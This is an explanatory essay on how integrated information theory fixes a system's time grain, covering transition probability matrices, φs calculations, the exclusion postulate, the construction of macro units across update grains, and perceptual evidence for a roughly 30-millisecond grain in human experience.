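# Integrated information theory's time grain, and what it implies for clocked and event-driven hardware

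## What does integrated information theory measure, and why does it need a time step?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, in 2004. It identifies consciousness with a physical property, the causal power that a system has over itself as an irreducible whole. Its mathematical procedure should in principle determine whether any system in any state is conscious, to what degree and in what way. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. The theory has also inspired a clinical measure, in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how varied the electrical response is. The response is less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider this encouraging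 but note that it fits weaker versions of IIT, and arguably rival theories, just as well.

IIT opposes computational functionalism, the view that having an experience is a matter of carrying out the right kind of computation. On that view, a brain and a computer that carry out the same computation have the same experience, however different their construction. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, reply that an experience is something a system is, a structure of causes and effects, and that what two systems do cannot settle whether they have the same experience. Details of construction that a functionalist can ignore, including timing, therefore become important. Most digital chips change state in time with a shared clock signal, while some chips modelled on the brain send signals only when something happens. Whether IIT treats the two differently depends on the time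 interval over which one looks for causes and effects.

### From experience to causal power

The theory starts from experience. Its "zeroth" axiom is that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. Five further axioms describe properties that Tononi and his colleagues hold to be true of every conceivable experience. Each has a corresponding postulate about the physical system that underlies the experience. *Axioms & Postulates* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) pairs them roughly as follows.

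| Name | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the system's causal power... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | acts on the system itself |
| Information | is one specific experience | picks out a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | is a single whole | belongs to the units together and does not reduce to separate groups |
| Exclusion | is definite, containing neither less nor more than it does | belongs to one definite set of units |
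| Composition | has a structure of parts and relations | has a structure too, because subsets of units have overlapping causes and effects |

A property fails as a candidate axiom if one can conceive of an experience that lacks it. Albantakis and colleagues reject several features, including space, the sense of self and the feeling that time flows, because people can imagine experiences without them and sometimes have such experiences in meditation or under drugs. The time step in IIT therefore comes from its description of physical systems, not from the feeling of time.

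"Physical" has a narrow meaning here. Something exists physically if an investigator can change its state and observe an effect on something else, and can also observe something else changing its state. Tononi and his colleagues call this cause–effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference". They give no further role to mass, charge or laws of nature. The analysis uses only a full record of which states lead to which others, found by putting the system into every possible state and observing what follows. For this record, they assume that the system has a finite number of units that change in discrete steps.

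### The transition probability matrix

That record is the transition probability matrix, or TPM. Suppose two switches, A and B, update together. B always copies A's previous state. A copies B's previous state nine times out of ten and takes the opposite state the tenth time. Each row of the TPM below is a state that an investigator might impose, and the numbers are the probabilities of what follows after one update.

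| State now | Next: both off | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A on | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B on | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every row counts equally, including rows for states the system would never enter if left alone. IIT concerns what a system could do from each state, so how often the system normally enters that state doesn't matter.

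Researchers compute these quantities with a software package called PyPhi. Its *Transition probability matrix conventions* describe a more compact layout, which lists the probability that each unit will be on at time t+1 given the state of the whole system at time t. The "1" in "t+1" stands for some length of time that the table doesn't specify.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

The first number calculated from the TPM is system integrated information, written φs ("small phi"). *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure that IIT 4.0 uses. The two switches are enough to show how it works.

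If only A is on, the most likely next state is "only B on", with probability 0.9. If the present state were unknown and every state equally likely, that outcome would have probability 0.25. In the theory, the difference the present state makes is the outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to chance, which here is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.66. The first factor lowers the score when probability is spread over many outcomes, and the logarithm raises it when the outcome is much more likely than chance. A larger system can depart further from chance, but its probability can also be spread over more states, so size alone does not guarantee a high score.

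The next step is to compare the system with its parts. One cuts a connection by replacing its signal with random noise, then calculates how much less probable the outcome becomes. If noise replaces the signal from B to A, A's next state is a coin toss, and the probability of "only B on" falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.76. Cutting the connection from A to B lowers the probability to 0.45, a loss of 0.90. Cutting both gives a loss of 1.66, or 0.83 per connection. To find the weakest place, one divides each loss by the number of possible connections the cut severs, since otherwise a cut could look severe merely because it severs more of them. The weakest place here is the noisy connection from B to A, so the system's score for effects is 0.76.

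The same calculation, run backwards to ask which earlier state best accounts for the present one, also gives 0.76. Had the two differed, φs would have been the smaller. Tononi and his colleagues justify both choices, the weakest cut and the smaller of the two scores, by a "principle of minimal existence": nothing exists more than the least it exists. A pair in which A drives B but B has no influence on A gets a φs of zero, because cutting the missing connection costs nothing. (The formulas are still changing. Tononi and Boly describe a newer definition of the underlying measure, so the numbers above belong to the 2023 version.)

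φs determines which system is conscious, and structure integrated information, written Φ ("big phi"), is meant to give the quantity of that system's consciousness. Φ is the sum of the irreducibility of the system's distinctions and relations. A distinction is a subset of units that has a cause and an effect within the system, and a relation is an overlap among those causes and effects. The values of φs and Φ can differ greatly. By the upper bounds that Tononi and Boly give, two units can support at most three distinctions and seven relations, while ten units can support 1,023 distinctions and close to 10³⁰⁸ relations.

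Barrett and colleagues object to treating a high Φ simply as "more consciousness". Φ is measured at one moment, and a grid of inactive logic gates can reach any Φ if it is large enough. On their account, such a grid would have one unchanging experience of empty space. That is a strange result for the theory, but less alarming than a vast mind.

### Why the answer depends on the time step

Observing the two switches less often can change their φs, even though the switches themselves stay the same. Suppose the investigator sets their state, lets two updates pass and only then looks. By then, each switch's state has passed to the other switch and back. If only A was on at the start, the most likely state after two updates is again "only A on", with probability 0.81. In the new TPM, each switch depends only on its own earlier state, so cutting the connections between them makes no difference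 and φs for the pair is zero. Over three updates, each switch again depends on the other's earlier state, and φs is about 0.53.

IIT's rule for building a long time step out of short ones is more complex than this sampling, but the example still shows that "the causal power of this device" is an incomplete description without a time interval.

A signal takes something like a millisecond to cross from one neuron to the next. If an investigator tabulated how the states of two connected neurons change over one nanosecond, almost every state would lead back to itself, because neither cell would have had time to affect the other, and the pair would have almost no integration. A table made over a millisecond would show an influence between them, and both tables would be correct. Barrett and colleagues list the interval as one of three "grainings" on which the theory's results depend, along with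 the division of matter into units and the definition of each unit's states. Albantakis and colleagues observe that the interval could be minutes, milliseconds or microseconds, so the theory needs a reason to prefer one.

### Exclusion and the principle of maximal existence

The reason is the exclusion postulate, which the theory applies first to a system's borders. In a worked example with three units, a, B and C, Albantakis and colleagues find that the pair aB has a φs of 0.17, the three units together 0.13 and the unit a alone 0.04. All three candidates are irreducible to some degree, but because they all contain a, exclusion allows only one of them to be a substrate of consciousness. The pair qualifies because its φs is highest, and the theory calls such a substrate a complex. The search then repeats on the remaining units until every unit belongs to exactly one complex. Most of these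 complexes are tiny.

This choice rests on the principle of maximal existence, according to which what exists is what exists the most. Albantakis and colleagues argue that if a set of units exists as one thing because its φs is maximal, then overlapping sets with lower φs do not, for the same reason. Tononi and Boly add that a unit can support the causal power of only one such entity at a time. The principle applies to grain as well as borders, so φs is also compared between larger units and the smaller ones that make them up, and between longer updates and the shorter ones that make them up.

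The motivation from experience is easiest to see for borders. A person looking at a bedroom sees both the left and right sides, not just the left, and she does not see a periphery that extends behind her head. The link is looser for time. An update interval in one's experience is much harder to notice than the edge of one's visual field. Scholarpedia's article *Integrated information theory* gives an older version of the axiom, which described consciousness as definite "in content and spatio-temporal grain". In the 2023 version, the axiom is only that experience is "this whole", and the demand for a definite grain of units and updates appears among the postulates.

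Barrett and colleagues question the exclusion axiom even for borders. They consider it a reasonable assumption, but arguably the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection. Tononi and Boly defend it with a thought experiment in which someone conceives of an experience with less in it. They argue that this experience would still be exactly the whole that it is. The argument seems right, but it shows only that each experience is definite. It does not rule out a second, smaller experience occurring at the same time in part of the same brain, which a person could hardly discover by inspecting her own experience. The principle of maximal existence has to exclude it. Tononi and Boly allow that the postulates, unlike the axioms, can be denied without absurdity, and that one can perfectly well consider a system with "arbitrary borders and grain" from outside. The uniqueness of the time grain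 therefore depends on an argument about what makes a good explanation, and introspection cannot settle it.

The philosopher Tim Bayne goes further and doubts that the axioms are self-evident. He reads exclusion as the claim that consciousness is never vague, which several philosophers reject. In the Brains blog's *Symposium on Bayne, "On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness"*, Hedda Hassel Mørch answers that most of these philosophers reject it for theoretical reasons, not on the basis of introspection. She also suggests that an axiom might gain support if experiments on people bear out the postulate derived from it. That would help exclusion only to the extent that its postulate can be tested.

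Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, worries about a conflict between the claim that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that a thing has it regardless of its surroundings, and the claim that being a maximum is extrinsic, because it depends on how a thing compares with others. The pair aB is conscious only because no overlapping set scores higher. If C had been wired so that the three units together scored 0.20, aB would not have been conscious, even if its own score had stayed at 0.17. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, concludes that one physical system could be conscious while an exact duplicate in other surroundings was not. He argues that IIT must give up exclusion to keep consciousness intrinsic.

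Barrett and colleagues reply that "intrinsic" in the axiom means something different: an experience exists independently of any outside observer's point of view, which does not imply that outside matter has no bearing on it. This reading agrees with *Intrinsicality* (Tononi, 2024), where the postulate requires assessing a system's causal power from the system's own perspective, not an onlooker's. The reply removes the contradiction between the two axioms but does not eliminate Blackmon's duplicates, so a reader who finds them unacceptable still has a reason to reject exclusion. Exclusion also applies to the time step. A set of units with a high φs over one millisecond is a complex at that grain only if no overlapping candidate, including the same units over a different interval, has a higher φs.

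## How does the theory find a system's own time grain?

For any system, IIT selects the combination of time step and unit size with the highest φs. To apply this rule, an investigator has to know which longer steps and larger units count as candidates, and how to derive their TPMs from the TPM of the shortest step. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for both, using φs as defined in the 2023 version of the theory. The paper calls the selected units "intrinsic units" because they make up the system from its own perspective and, according to IIT, account for its experience.

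### Building a macro unit

Micro units are the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe. Each has two states, and a micro update is the shortest step in the analysis. A macro unit combines several micro units, several micro updates, or both. It has four components:

- its micro constituents;
- its update grain τ, the number of micro updates that go into its state;
- a mapping g, which assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of states that the constituents could go through in τ updates;
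- its share of the background units, which lie outside the system but can carry signals between its units.

Many mappings are possible. Two micro units have four joint states, and there are 14 ways to label these 0 or 1 without giving them all the same label. Over two updates, the same pair can go through 16 sequences of states, which allow 65,534 mappings. Under the theory, the right mapping is whichever one gives the complex its highest φs.

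A macro unit, like a micro unit, can have only two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that a unit with three states would need a finer mechanism inside it to distinguish them. That mechanism's causal power would then raise the score at the macro grain, even though no cut between macro units could disrupt the mechanism. An experimenter may find it useful to record ten levels of activity in a group of neurons, but those levels cannot be the states of one intrinsic unit.

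The state of a macro unit depends on the last τ micro updates. For example, a macro unit with τ = 3 that consists of one micro unit could be on whenever that micro unit was on in at least two of the last three updates.

| Micro update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro state | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

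The macro state changes at updates 4 and 7, but with other inputs it could have changed at any update from 4 onwards, because the window slides along one micro update at a time. An update grain of 30 milliseconds, which Marshall and colleagues tentatively suggest for the human brain, would therefore not divide experience into frames like those of a film. To measure causal power, however, one compares a window with the next window that does not overlap it, such as the state at update 3 with the state at update 6 in the table.

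An investigator can also build macro units out of smaller macro units, which Marshall and colleagues call meso units. The update grains then multiply. In their example, a meso unit covers four micro updates and a macro unit covers two meso updates, so the macro unit's τ is 2 × 4 = 8 micro updates. Working in levels also reduces the number of mappings. Four micro units over a single update have 65,534 possible mappings, but grouping the units into two pairs first leaves at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that such hierarchies, which are common in biology, help large systems hold together as complexes.

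Units in the same complex may differ in grain. One might have a τ of 2 and its neighbour a τ of 8. The system's grain is then a list with one entry per unit, and a single row of its macro TPM gives the first unit's state two micro updates ahead and the second's eight ahead. So a system can have a definite grain in IIT's sense without having one time step that all its units share. None of the worked examples in *Intrinsic units* mixes update grains, and it is hard to guess how often a mixture would maximize integrated information.

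### Which groupings qualify

Without some restriction, an investigator could declare any collection of micro units to be a macro unit, even if they had no influence on one another, and then pick the mapping with the best score. Albantakis and colleagues had already warned that this would make "something out of nothing". The theory therefore requires a macro unit to be "maximally irreducible within". Its constituents, taken together as a system, must have a φs that is above zero and higher than that of any other valid system built from the same micro units, at time grains no longer than the macro unit's own.

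Marshall and colleagues illustrate the test with four micro units at the corners of a square. Horizontal neighbours strongly influence each other, and the authors ask whether two vertical neighbours could form a macro unit. With no vertical connections, a vertical pair has a φs of zero and fails. If a very weak connection raises a unit's chance of turning on by one percentage point, the pair has a φs of 0.005, but it still fails because each unit alone has a φs of 0.024. If the connection raises that chance by 25 points, the pair has a higher φs than either unit alone and passes.

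A complex must have a higher φs than every system that overlaps it, including larger ones, whereas a macro unit only needs a higher φs than what lies inside it. The requirement differs because the theory maximises the φs of the complex, and a unit exists only as part of one. If a unit also needed a higher φs than every larger group that contained it, no complex could have a higher φs than its own units.

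The test makes the search recursive. One starts with the micro units, looks for systems of them that pass the test, treats these as possible units, and searches again for systems that contain them. The procedure stops when it yields nothing new, which must happen eventually because macro units cannot share constituents.

### From the micro table to the macro table

For a given set of candidate units, running the micro TPM forward for τ updates and translating the result with g can credit two units with the same causal power. Over several updates, a signal from one macro unit can reach another through the constituents of a third, or through a background unit that serves two macro units at once. Marshall and colleagues therefore reject this shortcut and calculate the macro TPM in four steps.

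**Step 1** replaces some connections with noise. The choice of connections depends on J, the macro unit whose next state one wants to calculate, so one repeats the step for every unit in the system.

| Micro unit | Inputs that stay intact | Inputs that become noise |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent of J | All | None |
| Constituent of another macro unit | None | All |
| Background unit assigned to macro unit K (which may be J) | Those from K's constituents and from K's share of the background | All others |
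| Background unit assigned to no macro unit | None | All |

Suppose that macro unit 1 drives macro unit 2, which drives macro unit 3, and that τ is 2. In the calculation of unit 3's next state, unit 2's constituents start in their real state and can act on unit 3 at once. But their inputs are noise, so they cannot pass on anything from unit 1 at the second update. If they could, their causal power would be counted twice, as unit 2's effect on unit 3 and as part of unit 1's effect.

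Background units are also assigned in whichever way gives the complex its highest φs. Within a complex, each background unit can belong to at most one macro unit, though separate complexes can share one. The assignment makes no difference when τ is 1, because a signal has no time to pass through a background unit on the way.

These rules matter a great deal for long time steps. In the earlier example of two switches that copy each other's previous state, one with a 10% error rate, looking only at every third update gave a φs of about 0.53. If each switch is instead treated as a unit with τ = 3 whose macro state is its latest micro state, φs is zero. Switch A's state after three updates depends on B's state after two, but the calculation for A treats B's inputs as noise, so A is equally likely to end up on or off whatever states the switches started in. A longer step can add causal power between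 two units only if signals spend the extra time inside a unit or in background units assigned to it, rather than travelling through other units of the system.

**Step 2** extends the modified table from single updates to sequences. For τ = 2, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first state given the present state, multiplied by the probability of its second state given its first.

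**Step 3** removes the background units from the table by averaging over their possible starting states. For effects, only their actual present state counts. For causes, one uses the earliest micro state in the current window to infer which state they were probably in τ updates ago, just before that window began. Marshall and colleagues put this step after the second so that the background can start from its actual state and change from update to update, which lets it carry signals that a frozen background could not.

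**Step 4** translates sequences of micro states into macro states. A macro unit is set to "on" by putting its constituents through every sequence that counts as on, each equally often. In the majority example above, four of the eight sequences count as on (111, 110, 101 and 011), and the micro unit ends on in three of them. IIT assumes that the micro system is Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. Only the last micro state in the window therefore directly affects what happens next, and the earlier ones matter only in determining whether the macro unit counts as on. So a macro unit that is on has the same effect as a micro unit that is on three times out of four, and under the same majority rule a longer window would weaken that effect further.

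The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* illustrates the fourth step. It has two micro units, A and B, which are both off. Each unit's chance of being on after the next update is 95% if both are on, 6% if it is off and its neighbour is on, and 5% otherwise. At the micro grain the pair has a φs of only 0.005, because replacing one unit's signal with noise hardly changes what the other will do. Each unit alone has a φs of zero, so the pair passes the test and can form a macro unit. The best mapping counts the macro unit as on only when A and B are both on. With τ = 1, the macro unit's TPM is as follows.

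| Macro state now | Next: off | Next: on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| On | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

The top row is an average over three micro states (neither on, only A on, only B on). If the macro unit's current state were unknown, it would be off next with probability 0.547; given that it is off now, the probability is 0.997. This gives 0.86 for effects, and the same calculation run backwards gives 0.79 for causes. φs is the smaller of the two, 0.788, which is more than 150 times the value for the pair at the micro grain.

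This pair, with a φs of 0.005, passes the test because its members score zero alone, whereas a pair with the same φs in the square of four units failed because its members scored higher alone. The test only compares a candidate unit with its parts, so two weakly integrated units can still become one very effective unit. Whether that is a flaw depends on how seriously one takes the warning about making something out of nothing. Marshall and colleagues use the phrase "nearly nothing" for what the test should exclude, and a reader could fairly apply it to 0.005.

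The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects to the equal weighting of macro states, which earlier work by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his collaborators also used. He argues that the probabilities of the macro states should follow from those of the micro states. In the two-unit example, three of the four micro states count as off, so "off" should have a weight of three quarters, but the macro analysis gives it one half. Aaronson's weights change the macro unit's score to about 0.36, which is still far above 0.005. Much of the gain therefore comes from counting A and B as one unit, which means no cut can pass between them.

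IIT's defence of equal weights is that, from the system's own perspective, the macro unit has only two alternatives, on and off, and the number of micro states behind each is visible only from outside. This is consistent with the rest of the theory, but it gives no independent reason for equal weights to someone who doubts that such a system has a perspective.

### When a longer step helps

A single micro unit can never have its highest φs at a longer time step. If a unit keeps its state with probability 0.9 at every update, its φs over one update is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.76. Over two updates, if the macro state is the latest micro state, the unit has the same state again with probability 0.82, and φs falls to 0.59. Over three it is 0.45. A different mapping doesn't raise φs above 0.76 either. For example, if the macro unit counts as on only when the micro unit was on at both of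 two updates, φs is 0.36 in the on state. Each update adds noise, and a single unit can't compensate by becoming more integrated, because it has no parts to integrate. A longer step can have the highest φs only in a system of several interacting units.

Marshall and colleagues give two examples with more units, each using a different kind of mapping. One is coarse-graining, in which a macro unit's state depends only on how many of its constituents are on, like an average in statistical physics. The example has two pairs of micro units. A unit is very likely to turn on if both members of the other pair are on, and unlikely to otherwise. The best system at the micro grain is either pair, with a φs of 0.044. All four units together have a φs of only 0.020, so they could not form a single macro unit. If each pair becomes a macro unit that is on when both members are on, the two macro units largely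 copy each other. When one is on, the other will be on at the next step with a probability of at least 0.79; when it is off, the probability is below 0.03. The φs of this system is 1.004. The grouping helps because a pair's state predicts what follows much better than one micro unit's state does. Since τ is 1 here, the whole gain comes from using larger units, not a longer time grain.

Black-boxing takes the state of one constituent, the output, and ignores the rest. This is closer to how biologists think of a neuron, whose parts do different specialised jobs that an average would obscure. The black-boxing example is the only one of the three in which τ exceeds 1. It has eight micro units, all on, arranged in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, A and B each roughly copy G, the output of the right half. C, the output of the left half, tends to be on if A or B was on. D responds to A,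 B and C, and weakly influences A and B in turn.

At the micro grain, the highest φs of any set of these units is 0.135. The four units of each half together score 0.030, which is higher than the score of any subset of them, so each half qualifies as a macro unit. Marshall and colleagues define the left half's state as the state of C after two updates, and treat the right half in the same way. The resulting system of two macro units has a φs of 1.118.

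The wiring explains why two updates work well. A signal needs one update to go from G to A and B, and a second to go from there to C. Over a single update, C responds only to units in its own half, so the output of one half could not affect the output of the other. With τ = 2, the signal crosses between the halves at the first update and travels within the receiving half at the second, which the noising rules allow. The example also depends on D. Without its feedback, signals would pass through each half in one direction only, so the half would have a φs of zero at the micro grain and could not be a macro unit.

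Both results show that a macro grain can beat the micro grain. They do not identify the winning grain, as Marshall and colleagues point out themselves. In the eight-unit example they evaluated the micro systems and then one macro system, whose mapping and time step they had chosen because the wiring suggested them. A complete search would be hopeless even here. Four units over two updates can go through 256 sequences, which allow about 10⁷⁷ mappings for one macro unit at one value of τ. It is therefore possible that these eight units have a higher φs at τ = 3, or with another mapping at τ = 2. (The numbers would also change under the revised φs of Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, which requires some unpredictability for a high score.)

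### How the procedure changed between 2016 and 2026

*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) used coarse-graining to compare integrated information across grains. At that time, the theory used an older version of Φ where it now uses φs, so values from this period are not comparable with those above. In a typical example from PyPhi's *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, Φ rises from 0.114 for a network at the micro grain to 0.597 for two macro units.

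An early example from Hoel and his collaborators involves only the time grain. Two units each respond to a burst of two spikes from the other with a burst of two spikes. Over one update they look unreliable, because a single spike does not show whether a burst is under way. Over two updates, each copies the other perfectly. These units remember an earlier input, so they are not Markovian. The 2026 procedure assumes a Markovian micro system, so applying it to this example would require additional micro units to represent the memory.

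Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, added black boxes. Their examples are especially relevant to hardware because they consist of noise-free logic gates with delays. In one, three XOR gates are connected to each other, and every signal between them passes through a gate that copies it, delaying it by one update. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs was on. The nine gates have a Φ of 0.25 at the micro grain. If each XOR gate forms a black box with the two copying gates that feed it, and the time step is two updates, Φ is 1.875. The copying gates were weak links because knowing that one of them is off doesn't help predict the XOR gate's next state, which depends equally on the other input. With the copying gates inside the boxes, pairs of XOR gates jointly constrain the whole system, and any cut damages all of these constraints.

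A larger circuit has 55 NOR gates in five groups of eleven. Each gate is on only when all its inputs were off. Marshall and colleagues found three grains at which Φ was higher than at any neighbouring grain.

| Description of the circuit | Units | Micro updates per time step | Φ (older version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| AND and OR gates | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
| Majority gates, one per group | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

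Φ fell as the time step went from one update to two and was highest at four, so someone who lengthened the step gradually and stopped when Φ first dropped would have picked the wrong grain. Most other groupings had a Φ of zero, because no single time step allowed all of their units to affect one another. According to IIT, only the highest of the three peaks could correspond to consciousness, though the others may still be useful levels for an engineer to study.

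In the same paper, Marshall and colleagues come closer to a real search, using a model of the fission yeast cell cycle with eight interacting elements. They tried every grouping into black boxes, every choice of output, and time steps of two, three and four updates, which gave 124,176 macro systems. On average, about 0.2% of these had a Φ above zero in any given state. Four macro systems were local peaks in every state of the cycle that they could analyse, one with a time step of three updates and three with a time step of four. They did not try longer steps, which they note might have revealed more peaks.

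The 2026 procedure is more general than the 2018 one, in which every black box in a system had the same time step and background units stayed fixed. Now units can have different update grains, the background can change and carry signals, and the mapping can be anything between an average and a single output.

The most consequential change is that the 2026 procedure cuts only between macro units. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues calculated the effects of macro units on one another but tested whether the system was integrated by cutting connections between micro units, sometimes within a single macro unit. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) did the same, and PyPhi's documentation describes macro calculations in the same way. The micro cuts ensured that unconnected micro units could not count as an integrated system, however cleverly they were grouped. But they contradicted the claim that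 the system consists of macro units from its own perspective. The requirement that each unit be maximally irreducible within now guards against arbitrary groupings instead.

The new guard excludes some systems that the old one accepted, including the three delayed XOR gates. In each of their black boxes, two copying gates feed an XOR gate that does not connect back to them. Signals run through the box in only one direction, so its constituents have a φs of zero and the box is not a macro unit under the 2026 rules. The majority gates in the 55-gate circuit would fail for the same reason if their eleven NOR gates form layers without feedback, as circuits for such functions usually do. In the current version of IIT, a component with a delay of two updates from input to output can have an update grain of two only if it also contains feedback.

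## What time grain does the theory assign to human experience, and has this been tested?

Nobody can run this procedure on a human brain, because it would require compiling the brain's TPM at the micro grain, which is not feasible. The 30 milliseconds that Marshall and colleagues suggest is therefore an estimate that assumes the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns. Minicolumns are narrow columns of cells in the cortex, typically with 100 to 1,000 neurons each. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will that draws on IIT, also uses minicolumns as an example to explain that if they were the intrinsic units, neither single neurons nor larger brain regions could be.

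Marshall and colleagues support the 30-millisecond figure with experiments on perception, not a calculation about minicolumns. In these experiments, two stimuli seem simultaneous if they follow each other closely enough, and a stimulus that changes fast enough seems static. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) uses the same figure but assumes that the units are single neurons. So the estimate is a fact about perception, which IIT's proponents expect φs to match. They think it would match because of the speed of synapses and cells, since the grain should be the interval over which neurons affect one another most effectively.

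Marshall and colleagues say that a definite grain can explain why someone watching a film at 30 frames per second is conscious of motion but not of individual neurons firing. Each frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, so a new picture arrives roughly once per update. A spike, the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals, lasts about one millisecond, and one spike more or less would rarely change the state of a unit containing hundreds of neurons. This example illustrates the theory but hardly supports it, because viewers also see motion at 24 frames per second, and a visual system too slow to register the gaps between frames would produce the same effect whether or not IIT is true.

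### The grain and the feeling of time passing

An experience can seem to last much longer than its grain of 30 milliseconds. Someone who hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony hears it as following three others, which are still in some sense present. Estimates of how long this felt present lasts mostly range from 300 milliseconds to three seconds. Comolatti and colleagues argue that a single brain state, defined over about 30 milliseconds, can contain the whole felt present.

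The model is a row of seven units, a to g. Each unit influences one neighbour strongly, itself less strongly and its other neighbour only weakly. A second row, outside the conscious system, feeds sounds into the first and acts as a delay line. A note first turns on g, then f about 30 milliseconds later, and so on down to a. At any moment, the first row holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds. If d and g are on, one note is sounding now and another sounded about 90 milliseconds ago.

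According to IIT, the feeling of flow depends on the lopsided wiring. This trace alone would not produce it, because the trace represents time only to someone who already knows how to read it. Comolatti and colleagues calculated the causes and effects of all 127 possible groups of units and found that 79 were irreducible. For the group c, d, e and f, the cause lies in d, e and f, towards the present, while the effect lies in c, d and e, towards the past. They identify this consistent asymmetry with the feeling that each moment slips away. In their account of felt space, the wiring is symmetrical, so a group's cause and effect cover the same units and nothing seems to flow.

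On this account, time can seem to flow within a single state, even though nothing changes while that state lasts. The time grain sets how long the shortest moment a person can experience is, and the number of units in the row sets how long the whole present is. A present of three seconds would need a row of about 100 units at 30 milliseconds each. The model also predicts that artificially activating units near one end of the row would make a sound seem to happen now, while activating those near the other end would make it seem to have happened a moment ago.

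The calculation covers only the seven-unit model, where the 30 milliseconds is also an assumption. Comolatti and colleagues conjecture that such rows exist in the parts of the cortex that process sound, but acknowledge that little is known about them. Because IIT does not count flow among the essential properties of experience, a system could have a definite time grain and no sense of time passing.

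### What the theory predicts about spikes

Marshall and colleagues make two predictions. The first is that experience changes only when an intrinsic unit changes state at its own update grain. Faster events, such as an ion channel opening, affect how the brain works but do not in themselves affect experience.

The second is stricter and follows from the rule that intrinsic units have only two states. Suppose a minicolumn counts as on whenever at least 50 of its neurons have fired in the last 30 milliseconds. It stays on if 80 neurons fire instead of 60, or if the same spikes arrive in a different order within the window. The person's experience should then be exactly the same, even if the change clearly affects the rest of the brain.

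Those effects make the prediction hard to test. A change in spike timing in one area can make a unit elsewhere switch state a few milliseconds later, and under IIT, experience could then change. A fair test would have to keep every intrinsic unit in the same state, so the experimenter would need to know how spikes map onto states, which nobody can calculate for the cortex. Unless experimenters fix the mapping in advance, a defender of IIT can dismiss any contrary result by saying that some unit must have switched.

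The clearest evidence against the prediction would come from an experiment that fixed the units and the mapping in advance, changed only the timing of spikes within those states, and found that people's experience still changed. A less direct test would compare the time grain of perception with the time step at which integrated information in the brain is highest. If the first were reliably about 30 milliseconds and the second were one millisecond or 300, the mismatch would count against the theory.

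### The time grain of perception

For the first number, Marshall and colleagues cite *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White, 2018). White, a psychologist, reviews perceptual experiments and recordings of brain rhythms, none of which measure integrated information. He is a surprising source, because he concludes that the evidence does not consistently support any proposed frame duration. The intervals vary greatly from task to task. He makes the case again in a letter to *Inference* (2022).

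| Task | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing two sounds rather than one | from about 5 ms | White |
| Detecting that two visual stimuli are not simultaneous | under 10 ms in several studies | White |
| Judging the order of two stimuli, or noticing flicker | 10–60 ms | Comolatti and colleagues |
| Reading a word whose letters appear at different times | up to 80 ms | Inference |
| Seeing a broken square when its corners appear in succession | 240 ms | Inference |
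| Recognising a letter from two successive sets of dots | up to 500 ms | Inference |

In one experiment that White describes in the letter, Frank Scharnowski and his colleagues showed people two vertical bars for 30 milliseconds, one above the other and slightly out of line. A second pair, out of line in the opposite direction, then appeared in the same place for another 30 milliseconds. People saw only one pair, whose offset was a weighted average of the two. A magnetic pulse to the brain 45 to 120 milliseconds after the first pair appeared made the second pair dominate, while a pulse at 145 to 370 milliseconds made the first dominate. The brain must therefore have kept information about both pairs for at least 370 milliseconds, although nobody saw them separately. Two 30-millisecond pictures can thus merge completely, even though people can hear two sounds five milliseconds apart as distinct.

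A threshold of five milliseconds does not refute a grain of 30 milliseconds, for two reasons. First, IIT's window slides continuously. These results would be a serious problem for a theory that cut experience into fixed 30-millisecond frames and treated everything within a frame as simultaneous, because two events five milliseconds apart would fall into different frames only one time in six, and people could not reliably tell them apart. Second, the brain can turn a tiny difference in time into a difference in which units are on. For example, it uses microsecond differences between the ears to work out where a sound is coming from, and the listener hears a direction rather than a delay. For the same reason, a threshold of 30 milliseconds would not confirm that the grain is 30 milliseconds.

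The variety of intervals is harder for IIT to explain. White thinks different perceptual processes gather information over different intervals and deliver their results piecemeal. IIT could accommodate some of this variety, since units in one complex may differ in grain. But then 30 milliseconds would be the grain of only some units, and Marshall and colleagues write that only one time scale matters from the conscious subject's perspective.

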